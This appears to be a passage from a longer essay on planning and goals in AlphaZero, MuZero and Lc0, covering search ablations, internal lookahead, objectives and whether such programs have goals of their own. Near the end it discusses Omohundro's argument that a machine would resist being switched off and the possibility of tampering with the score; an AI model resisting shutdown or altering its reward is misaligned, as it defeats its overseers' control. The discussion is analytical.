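*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well AlphaZero and Lc0 play chess with and without search. Its Elo ratings come from a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

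| Program | Policy only | Value only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Lc0 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A program that chooses moves by value alone has to evaluate the position after each legal move, so the middle column already includes one move of lookahead.

AlphaZero loses 693 Elo points without search, so the full program has an expected score of about 98% against its own policy. Search still matters with a better network. Lc0's policy is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, yet Lc0 loses 566 points without search. These figures may understate how much search contributed in DeepMind's matches, where AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions per second.

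Ruoss and colleagues also gave the programs 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves. AlphaZero's policy solved 56.1%, its value network with one move of lookahead 82.0%, and the full search 95.6%. One move of lookahead with a good evaluation therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the policy and the full search in puzzles. It accounted for less than a third of the gap in rating, so searching further seems to help more in whole games than in puzzles.

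### What search contributes during training

Switching off the search in a finished program reveals only part of what search contributes, because the network also learned from searches during training. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated three uses of search in MuZero: producing the targets that the policy learns to imitate, choosing moves in the training games, and choosing moves in the final test.

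The experiments used eight tasks. Three were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes. Two were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. The other three involved controlling simulated bodies, namely a double pendulum (Acrobot), a running cheetah and a humanoid that has to stand up. Results are given on a scale where 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the complete MuZero.

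| Variant | Targets for the policy | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

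Most of the benefit came from search during training. Better targets and better training games each added about 20 points to the One-Step variant, and together they added almost 44. Search in the final test added another ten points. Even the One-Step variant does some planning, since it uses the model to look one step ahead when it learns.

The medians hide large differences between tasks. The table below starts with the tasks that depend most on search in the final test:

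| Task | Data | Learn | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7% | −0.1% | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 86.2% | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 0.0% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7% | 46.0% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 75.7% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 104.9% | 67.6% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 109.4% | 91.9% | 100.3% |

In Hero and Minipacman, a network trained with search performed as well when it acted without search. In 9×9 Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40% when it played from the policy alone. The drop in performance was even larger in Acrobot. Results on the typical task in this set are therefore weak evidence about Go, which is much closer to the games AlphaZero plays.

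When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with one that uses no search, the program learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score. With search, it learned an effective policy using as few as six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how deep the search could go during training, and then tested the resulting policies without search. The limit made little difference on most tasks. Searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and 9×9 Go, which they had expected to need deep search.

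This is probably because lookahead accumulates over training, as each search uses a network that earlier searches have improved. After many rounds, the network's predictions can reflect consequences much further ahead than any single search reached.

This result concerns only how much search depth the program needs to learn a good policy. The policies in this comparison played without search, which is a serious handicap in Go. Greater depth still helped in Go, where the rank correlation between search depth and performance was 0.96 (1 would mean that every increase in depth brought an improvement). In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search made the policy worse.

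### Search in unfamiliar situations

Hamrick and colleagues tested the common argument that planning lets a program handle situations its habits do not cover. They trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then had them play in new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search helped more with the game's exact simulator, but the scores levelled off far below those of a program that had trained on the new type of maze. This was because the search still relied on a policy and value that did not fit the new mazes.

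The same dependence appeared with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action at one level before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each available action once and pick the one with the highest value, but this worked much worse than following the policy. The value network was apparently unreliable for actions that the program rarely took in training. MuZero's normal search avoids most of these errors because the policy steers it away from such actions.

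He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, looked for similar errors in the learned model itself. They trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a version of Lunar Lander without random events, and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of *h* actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted, *r̂*, with those the real game gave, *r*:

error = | Σₖ γᵏ (*r*ₜ₊ₖ − *r̂*ₜ₊ₖ) |

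The sum runs from *k* = 0 to *h* − 1, and γ is the discount. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with *h*, even for the actions MuZero tended to choose. They were larger for sequences it was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was also poor at evaluating the better policy that MuZero learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model predicts the wrong rewards for that policy.

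He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance by giving every action the same prior. Search with the learned model partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy's guidance restored, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the exact rules did, and it did not improve on the policy in Breakout.

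These conditions were harsher than those MuZero normally runs under. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues had also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and none of their tasks was a board game. Their findings are compatible with MuZero's success in long Go searches, where the policy was in place and could keep the search on lines the model predicts well. The policy mainly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also steers the search away from lines where the model is wrong.

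### Chess at grandmaster level without search

If a network can absorb the results of search, it should be able to play well without searching. Ruoss and colleagues tried this with a transformer of 270 million parameters. They took ten million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest prediction.

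Ruoss and colleagues' chess model, which plays without search, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which they class as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Search may still be necessary. The network learned its judgement from Stockfish's estimates, which would have taken one computer about 8,864 days of searching to produce. It remained weaker than Stockfish, and its rating against other programs was only 2,299, perhaps because programs punish tactical errors more reliably than humans do and do not resign lost positions.

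The network also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all lead to a certain win, it gives them nearly the same score. It has no record of its earlier choices, so it can start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by using Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had winning chances above 99%. The program therefore depended on search in one type of position, where it needed to follow a plan through.

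*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes networks built for playing strength rather than to copy a search-based engine. One example is a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. The network found the only move that draws and correctly judged the position as drawn. Searching further helps little in a fortress because the stronger side's advantage still looks the same many moves later. A trained network's judgement can therefore replace some lookahead and also cover positions that lookahead handles badly.

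### Lookahead inside the network

A network that plays well without a search tree might rely entirely on patterns in the current position, or it might work out future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in Lc0's policy network, which processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In these studies, a "move" is one side's turn, so the third move is the player's second, after the opponent's reply.

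They changed each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced its numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed puzzle. If the network's answer got worse, it must have been using information stored there. At the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to the probability of the correct move falling from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for almost all other squares.

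Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

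Together these results are strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move when it chooses the present one. They do not show how often it does so, because lookahead was likely to matter in the puzzles tested, and Jenner and colleagues make no claim about ordinary positions. Their analysis also followed only the best line in each puzzle, while a tree search compares many lines.

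Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The signal for the seventh was weak, and Cruz places that move near the network's limit. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had represented both. The results varied widely with the type of position, including how close checkmate was and which moves landed on the same square.

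Lookahead inside the network does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Lc0's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of which end in checkmate, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

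The signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had described also appeared in the forgotten puzzles. The difference was in the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The adjustment also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before, so the caution is probably useful in ordinary games, even though it leads to wrong moves in these positions.

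Tree search can correct the network's cautious habit. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Lc0's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them. The network's caution gave the correct move a low prior, so the search needed more simulations to settle on it. In puzzles the network already solved, the same late layers reduced the number of simulations needed.

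### What a planning score should measure

Search depth is a poor basis for scoring how well a program plans. One step of search can cover a fraction of a second or a whole turn, a search of the same size can help or hurt depending on what guides it, and much of a program's foresight is in its network rather than in the search.

Research on people supports scoring search and learned knowledge together. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a "plan-until-habit" model, in which a person thinks ahead to some depth and then relies on stored values for whatever lies beyond. AlphaZero's search has the same structure. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether chess experts are better mainly because they search deeper or because they recognise more patterns, and there is evidence on both sides. Few would say that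 an expert who sees the right move at once has less foresight than a novice who has to calculate it.

A better score would start with situations where distant consequences matter. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a way to find them in chess, in which researchers had Stockfish choose a move after a shallow search and again after a deep one, then measured how much better the second choice was. Where the difference is large, a player who does well must have taken later consequences into account, by calculation or by trained judgement. Human players, especially strong ones, spend more time thinking in such positions. AlphaZero's self-play uses 800 simulations for every move, regardless of how much a deeper search would improve the choice.

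The score should include results with and without search, because trained judgement and search, the two sources of foresight, have different strengths. Trained judgement is fast, but it depends on the situation resembling the training games. Search can correct errors in that judgement, as it does in the forgotten puzzles, provided that its model and evaluations are still accurate. Both can fail when conditions change, so the agents should also be tested under changed conditions. The maze experiments suggest that MuZero would do much worse on such a test than on familiar tasks.

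Finally, we need to measure whether a program's choices fit together over time. Dung's higher levels of planning require coherent plans, which a test of single moves cannot detect. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' network could pick a winning move on every turn and still fail to win the game.

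## Who sets the goal, and what the programs can do about it

All the planning in AlphaZero and MuZero serves an objective that DeepMind chose. Game results train the network, which guides the search, and the program cannot change the objective at any of these stages.

### From the final score to the next move

The objective enters AlphaZero's training at the end of each game, when the code that contains the rules scores the final position as −1, 0 or +1. This score trains the value directly, but it affects the policy only through the search's visit counts, which depend on the values.

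AlphaZero's search also uses the real result when it reaches a finished game. MuZero uses the result only in training, where Schrittwieser and colleagues treat it as a reward given on the last move of a board game, and never when it chooses a move. A trained MuZero's objective therefore exists only in its parameters, which give some positions higher values than others.

Atari scores vary enormously from game to game, so the network learns a compressed version of them. For a positive score *x*, this is

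*h*(*x*) = √(*x* + 1) − 1 + 0.001*x*

MuZero compresses rewards, so 100 points becomes about 9 and 10,000 points becomes about 109. This makes learning easier. MuZero reverses the compression before the search uses the numbers, so what counts as a good score doesn't change.

None of these steps can alter the objective. Training changes the network's parameters, the search changes visit counts and averages, and a move changes the board, but the code that scores the game is separate from all three. If the network misjudges which positions lead to a win, it is mistaken about how to reach the objective, and later training games tend to correct the mistake.

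The designers also decided when games should end early. Silver and colleagues scored chess and shogi training games as draws if they went on too long. For the 2017 matches, they set AlphaZero to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

The chess engine Lc0 lets users change its objective with a single setting. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists an option for what a draw is worth to White. At 0 the engine plays normal chess, and at −1 it counts a draw as a loss for White, as in "Armageddon" tie-break games. The search then uses the new objective with the same network, which has no access to the setting.

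### Fixed ends and learned means

A program with a fixed final goal can still have many intermediate ones. Stockfish's programmers wrote such goals into the 2016 version, giving it credit for extra pieces, mobility, a sound pawn structure, a safe king and having both bishops, among other things. AlphaZero started with no such list and had to learn what helps to win.

It learns this from average results, because the squared error in its loss is lowest when the value predicts the average result. Suppose that players who are a rook ahead win 90 of every 100 training games, draw eight and lose two. The value of such positions will settle near (90 − 2) / 100 = 0.88. The search will then favour moves that win a rook, although the program gets no reward for capturing one. In Dung's terms, this learned sensitivity to instrumental value is the minimal level of planning.

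These learned aims matter less than the result of the game. If capturing a rook lets the opponent give checkmate, the position after the capture has a low value, so the search avoids the capture. A program with a separate reward for captures might take the rook anyway.

AlphaZero learned its preferences among openings without anyone writing them into the program. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most popular human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all of them and played them frequently in training, without having seen a human game. This overlap with human practice suggests that many of its preferences follow from the game itself.

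### Winning by half a point

A program rewarded only for the result gains nothing from a larger margin of victory. In May 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

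In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) describe this as a limitation of the whole family of programs, including AlphaZero. When the programs are ahead, they choose inferior moves and often win narrowly. They also play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage and the probability of winning is a poor guide.

Morandin and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, rewarding the margin, would weaken the program. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 60 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by ten. The average margins are 0.45 and 11 points, so a program that maximised the average margin would pick the second move and usually lose.

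Their program, SAI, instead estimates the chance of winning with any number of bonus points *x*:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + *k* + *x*)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, *k* is the compensation that White gets for moving second (negative if the player is Black), and β measures how settled the game is. Suppose β is 1 and the player leads by ten points after compensation. A careless move that loses four points lowers the chance of winning from 99.995% to 99.75%, which barely affects the search. If the player had to win by more than ten points, the same move would lower the chance from 50% to about 2%. When SAI is ahead, it averages over a range of such imaginary handicaps, so that losing points has a larger effect on the search. Morandin and colleagues tested the idea on a small 7×7 board.

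### Dawdling in won endgames

Chess has no margin of victory, but a player can win quickly or slowly, and AlphaZero's objective treats both the same. A win in three moves and a win in 60 both score +1, and the board-game versions of the programs do not discount later rewards. Delaying a win therefore doesn't lower the expected score unless it risks a draw, for instance under the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

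Lc0 inherited this indifference, and in won positions it would often move its pieces back and forth without getting closer to checkmate, which its developers call "shuffling". In May 2020, Lc0 (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra output of the network that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped that the search would use this prediction to win in fewer moves, and that using it in training games would teach new networks not to shuffle.

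The added preference favours shorter wins and longer losses, but it is deliberately weak. By default, it applies only when the average value of a move is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and it changes the move's score by at most 0.03, so it cannot outweigh a large difference in the expected result. Karlson Pfannschmidt, a contributor to the project, told users in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960?* that with suitable settings they would probably see much less shuffling.

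Shuffling was a fault only by the developers' standards. It did not put the win at risk, so the program was already doing as well as its objective allowed, and more training towards the same objective would not have pushed it to win sooner. The developers had to add the preference for speed.

### Nothing to steer by in Montezuma's Revenge

MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, even though its objective there is as clear as in any other Atari game. Two programs that don't search, R2D2 and Ape-X, averaged 2,061 and 2,500 points in the same game.

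The search fails because it has no rewards to compare. Until MuZero scores its first points, every reward in its training data is zero, so the network learns to predict a reward and a value of zero everywhere. The search adds up these predictions and gives every action the same value, so only the exploration bonus distinguishes between them.

When the average values are equal, the search keeps choosing the action with the largest bonus, which evens out the bonuses and brings the visits roughly into proportion with the priors. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a long search will visit them in about the same proportions. The policy then trains on these visit counts and learns what it already predicted.

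In practice the network's predictions will never be exactly equal, and this could make the problem worse. If all the true values are zero, MuZero rescales the values in the tree in a way that magnifies small errors until they influence the search as strongly as real rewards would.

The first points therefore have to come from luck. If scoring took ten particular choices in a row, and the program picked at random from 18 actions, it would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game doesn't require such an exact sequence, but scoring takes many more than ten choices. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero from positions that human experts had reached. It averaged 57 points, compared with 25 for random play and 4,182 for humans, so starting from a better position did not make up for what it had failed to learn in training.

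MuZero had similar trouble in Venture, where it averaged 0.4 points, compared with 1,971 for R2D2 and 1,188 for the human testers. A person who has not yet scored can still decide to find out what is behind a door, but MuZero has no way to set itself such a task.

### Systems that generate their own goals

Researchers call a system autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair (*z*, *R*). The first part is a compact description of the goal, such as a location to reach, and the second is a function that measures progress towards it. (This *z* is not the game result in AlphaZero's loss.)

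In AlphaZero the reward function is a fixed part of the set-up. In an autotelic system it depends on the current goal, and the policy takes the goal as an input alongside the situation. The system learns in a loop:

1. It observes its situation and selects a goal.
2. It acts, using a policy that depends on that goal.
3. It scores the attempt with the goal's own reward function.
4. It updates its policy, and it may also update how it describes, scores and selects goals.

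Such a system can learn from failure by changing the goal afterwards. If it tries to reach a ladder and ends up at a rope, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of reaching the rope. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, it could therefore start learning long before it scored any points. Colas and colleagues note that self-generated goals can help where rewards are rare. A bonus for novelty or surprise is a simpler way to encourage exploration, and it does not require the system to represent a goal.

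Colas and colleagues call a system autotelic if it selects its own goals. They say it can also learn how to represent goals, which goals are possible, and how to measure success, but it still counts as autotelic if its designers supply all three.

Whether a program selects its own goals can depend on what one counts as part of the program. Agent57, an Atari program, chooses at the start of each game how much weight to give to the score and how much to internal rewards. Its developers described this choice as a technique for adjusting rewards, separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic, without any change to its code, if one counts the selection mechanism as part of the agent.

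Newer systems use language models, which can express a goal as a sentence. This greatly widens the choice of goals but creates new problems. One is that progress stalls when each new goal takes longer to master than the last. *HERAKLES* (2025) addresses this by training a high-level policy and a low-level one together and compiling skills in a hierarchy. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) acknowledges that no such system is open-ended in an absolute sense, because the implementation has limits even if the system's behaviour looks unbounded and it appears to choose its own goals.

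In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents could move, stack and throw objects, and keep notes, but they had no assigned task. One built a monument, placed eight blocks around it and hopped from block to block without touching the ground. Another spent most of its time arranging blocks into patterns and never climbed the raised platforms. When Cloos and colleagues later set tasks such as building a tall tower, agents with experience of the island generally did better than those without.

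These agents set themselves challenges that nobody had specified, which AlphaZero cannot do. But a file in each agent's workspace described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, and an automatic prompt told it to continue whenever it stopped. The models also learned from human writing, though they do not simply reproduce human interests. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose different goals than people did.

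### Whether learning gives a program goals

AlphaZero did not choose its goal, but it may still have one. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a system acts only if thought governs its behaviour, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its environment.
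2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

For example, a bird pecks at a red pellet and finds it tasty. This links the visual state that red pellets cause to pecking. From then on, the bird pecks because that state indicates a red pellet. A thermostat also has a state that tracks its environment and causes a response, but it fails the test because an engineer made the connection. Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning condition, partly because without it thermostats and plants would count as agents.

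Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. It has internal states correlated with pictures of pandas, and it learned to respond to them with the label "panda". It therefore meets all three conditions but does not seem to pursue anything. Its labels do not affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give one answer in order to make a later one possible.

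Butlin therefore adds a condition. The learning has to be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that the system comes to produce outputs because of what they contribute to success over a whole series of interactions. Reinforcement learning can do this by passing credit backwards. In Q-learning, a common method, the program adjusts its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how good an action is by a fraction of the error

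*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. If an action earns nothing but leads to a situation where a large reward is available, its estimate rises. Actions that lead to that action then gain credit in turn.

AlphaZero passes credit back more directly, by training the value of every position in a game on the final result. Butlin considers a similar method, Monte Carlo control, sufficient for agency. That method averages the total reward that followed each action. By this standard, AlphaZero and MuZero are agents and winning is their goal.

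AlphaZero and MuZero have goals in Butlin's sense because they learn, not because they plan. Butlin holds that planning with a model that a programmer supplied is not enough, because it involves no learning. A chess program with exact rules, a deep search and hand-written piece values would have no goal in that sense, however well it played.

The account also distinguishes between programs that play very similar moves. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned only to predict Stockfish's estimates. Butlin denies that a system which learned only to imitate another's behaviour is an agent, because its learning did not respond to the consequences of its moves. AlphaZero's policy also learns by imitation, but it imitates a search whose values come from the results of the program's own games.

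On Butlin's view, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. AlphaZero gradually becomes an agent during training and remains one in a match, when its parameters no longer change. If a computer filled a file with random numbers that happened to match AlphaZero's parameters exactly, the copy would play the same moves, but on Butlin's view it would have no goal because it hadn't learned anything. Butlin accepts the same conclusion about a "swampman", an exact replica of a person that forms by chance. By Dennett's test for goals, which Dung uses, the copy would have a goal, because attributing the goal of winning to it would predict its moves as well as it predicts AlphaZero's.

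Butlin explains why history matters by comparing learning with natural selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. Learning also preserves features because of their effects, so it can create functions too. A goal must also belong to a whole system whose learning connects its actions with later rewards, so a heart has a function but no goal. Butlin adds that having a goal in this sense is not the same as a person having a goal in mind.

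### Whether an assigned goal can be the program's own

Even if AlphaZero has a goal, that goal may belong to DeepMind. If the designers had swapped +1 and −1 in the scoring code, the same training would have produced an expert at losing, and nothing in the program would have counteracted the change. This is a good reason to doubt that AlphaZero has its own agenda in Franklin and Graesser's sense.

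The program's goal can differ from what its designers want, though. Lc0's developers wanted quick wins, but the program they trained won slowly. Someone who thinks the goal is really the designers' can reply that a thermostat in a draughty corner also fails to do what its owner wants, and nobody concludes that it has a goal of its own. On Butlin's account, Lc0 differs from the thermostat because it learned its behaviour from results.

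A stronger reply is that nobody chose their most basic goals. Evolution gave people hunger, fear and curiosity. Colas and colleagues similarly argue that the way people explore and pick up skills came from a process that favoured reproductive success. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, people have no goals of their own either.

The two cases differ somewhat. Evolution has no purposes, so no one else can claim the goal of a person's hunger as their own, whereas DeepMind's researchers had purposes that AlphaZero's victories served. But two parties can share a goal, as when an employee works hard to finish a company project that a manager assigned.

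The employee can also decide that the project is pointless and leave. This ability to revise goals distinguishes people from AlphaZero better than the origin of the goals does. Chai and Railton draw the same contrast between natural agents and most AI systems. They suggest that fixed responses need less thought but leave an agent less able to adapt and explore when circumstances change.

To revise a goal, a system has to represent it as one option among several and be able to compare the options. AlphaZero does neither, since its network has no input that describes the objective and its search compares only moves.

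Perhaps people only ever revise one goal by appealing to another, which also came from evolution or upbringing. Even so, no single goal has to stay fixed. Someone can give up a career for their family and later question what they owe their family. A simple autotelic system has less freedom, because it can switch goals but can't change the rule it uses to select them.

By Butlin's standard, a system can also propose new goals without having any. Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text has goals, because its outputs in training do not affect what it sees next. Such a model could still propose one new project after another. AlphaZero does have a goal by this standard, but it cannot propose an alternative.

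## The limits of the game world

A system that cannot change its goal could still pursue it by unwelcome means, such as tampering with the computer that keeps the score. AlphaZero and MuZero cannot do this, because they can observe and act only within the game.

### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaZero and MuZero choose from a fixed list of actions. Training changes the probability of each action but cannot add new ones to the list. In chess, the list has 4,672 entries, one for each combination of the 64 squares a piece can start from and 73 ways of moving it. The 73 ways are 56 moves of one to seven squares in any of eight directions, eight knight's moves, and nine promotions of a pawn to a piece other than a queen. The list for shogi has 11,259 entries. Go has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and the Atari games MuZero plays have 18.

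The input is just as limited. The chess network receives 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Of these, 112 cover the last eight positions, showing where each side's pieces stand and whether the position has occurred before. The other seven give the colour of the player to move, the number of moves so far, each side's castling rights, and how long the game has gone without progress. None of these numbers represents the computer, its off switch, the person playing against it or a clock.

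MuZero's Atari input is made up of screen images, which look more like the real world but are no wider in scope. Schrittwieser and colleagues shrink each image to 96 × 96 pixels and add the action that came before it, because an action in a video game may have no visible effect. Apart from these actions, the input includes only what appears on the screen, so it leaves out things like the room the computer is in.

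Whether the programs lose anything by having no contact with the outside world depends on the game. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The word "tree" refers to trees, which exist whether or not anyone talks about them, while a knight in chess has only the role that the rules give it. Go stones are like the knight. They refer to nothing outside the game, so a program confined to the game misses nothing they refer to. The Atari game Breakout is different, because a human player recognises a bat, a ball and a wall, while a program has only received pixels. Even there, Lyre thinks that playing may require only a grasp of the roles these things have in the game.

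The fixed format makes AlphaZero less flexible than a human player. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, or try to lose territory on purpose, without relearning the game. A trained copy of AlphaZero can do neither, because its designers built one board and one way of winning into it.

Some closed worlds are less rigid. In classical planning, a branch of AI that deals with fully specified puzzles, the rules describe types of action, such as stacking one block on another, and the number of objects can vary. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network on block-stacking puzzles with fewer than 30 blocks, and it then solved puzzles with 488 blocks without any search. The larger puzzles allow far more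 moves than the network met in training, but every move is still an instance of an action type that people defined.

### Inside or outside the environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Since he isn't in the game, he never has to consider what it might do to him, and he can treat himself as unchanging. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence. Her choices are events in that world, her mind is too small to hold a detailed model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can change or break.

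Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Theories of rational choice usually assume that agents are dualistic. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this assumption more exact by specifying that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy.

AlphaZero is in most respects a dualistic agent, one separate from its environment. Its inputs and outputs are completely defined, and no arrangement of chess pieces can damage its network. The results of games change its parameters only in training. Over millions of training games it improves enormously, but it never plans for this improvement, because no branch of its search tree represents a future in which the network is different.

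In one respect, though, AlphaZero is more like Emmy than Alexei. Alexei can hold the entire game in his head, so he knows what any sequence of button presses would do and is uncertain only about which game he is playing. AlphaZero has the exact rules of its closed world, but that world is too large for it to work out all their consequences. Go alone has around 10¹⁷² possible positions.

Dualistic agents also have difficulty when the environment contains a copy of the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses this problem for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI never considers a world that contains a second AIXI. AlphaZero avoids this problem, although it plays a copy of itself in every training game. Its search uses the same network for both players, so it doesn't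 need a theory of what its opponent is.

AlphaZero runs on physical chips that someone can switch off. In a 2008 talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess robot would resist this unless its makers designed it very carefully. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that a robot cannot play chess while it is switched off. AlphaZero cannot plan to prevent this, because chess has no position in which the machine is off, no value for such a position and no move that prevents it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a similar argument about chess programs in general, but accepts that the argument fails for a machine with a wider range of actions, such as an armed drone that has learned chess.

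AlphaZero's moves can have effects outside the game, such as discouraging an opponent or making the news. But the program receives no information about these effects and its reward does not depend on them, so training cannot teach it to bring them about.

### Decisions around the game

People decide when a game starts and under what conditions. When Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on Atari games, they let each game run for a random number of steps, up to 30, before MuZero took over, and stopped it after 30 minutes. In AlphaZero's 2017 matches, the organisers did not let any program calculate during its opponent's turn.

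AlphaZero's list of chess moves does not include resigning, so people added a rule with a 5% threshold for giving up. Stockfish and Elmo resigned after ten moves in a row with an evaluation equivalent to being nine pawns behind. Neither rule came from training, and changing AlphaZero's threshold would not require a new network.

Go is a partial exception. Passing is one of the 362 moves, and a game ends when both players pass in succession, so a Go program has some control over when the game stops. It can use that control badly, as one of the attacks described below shows.

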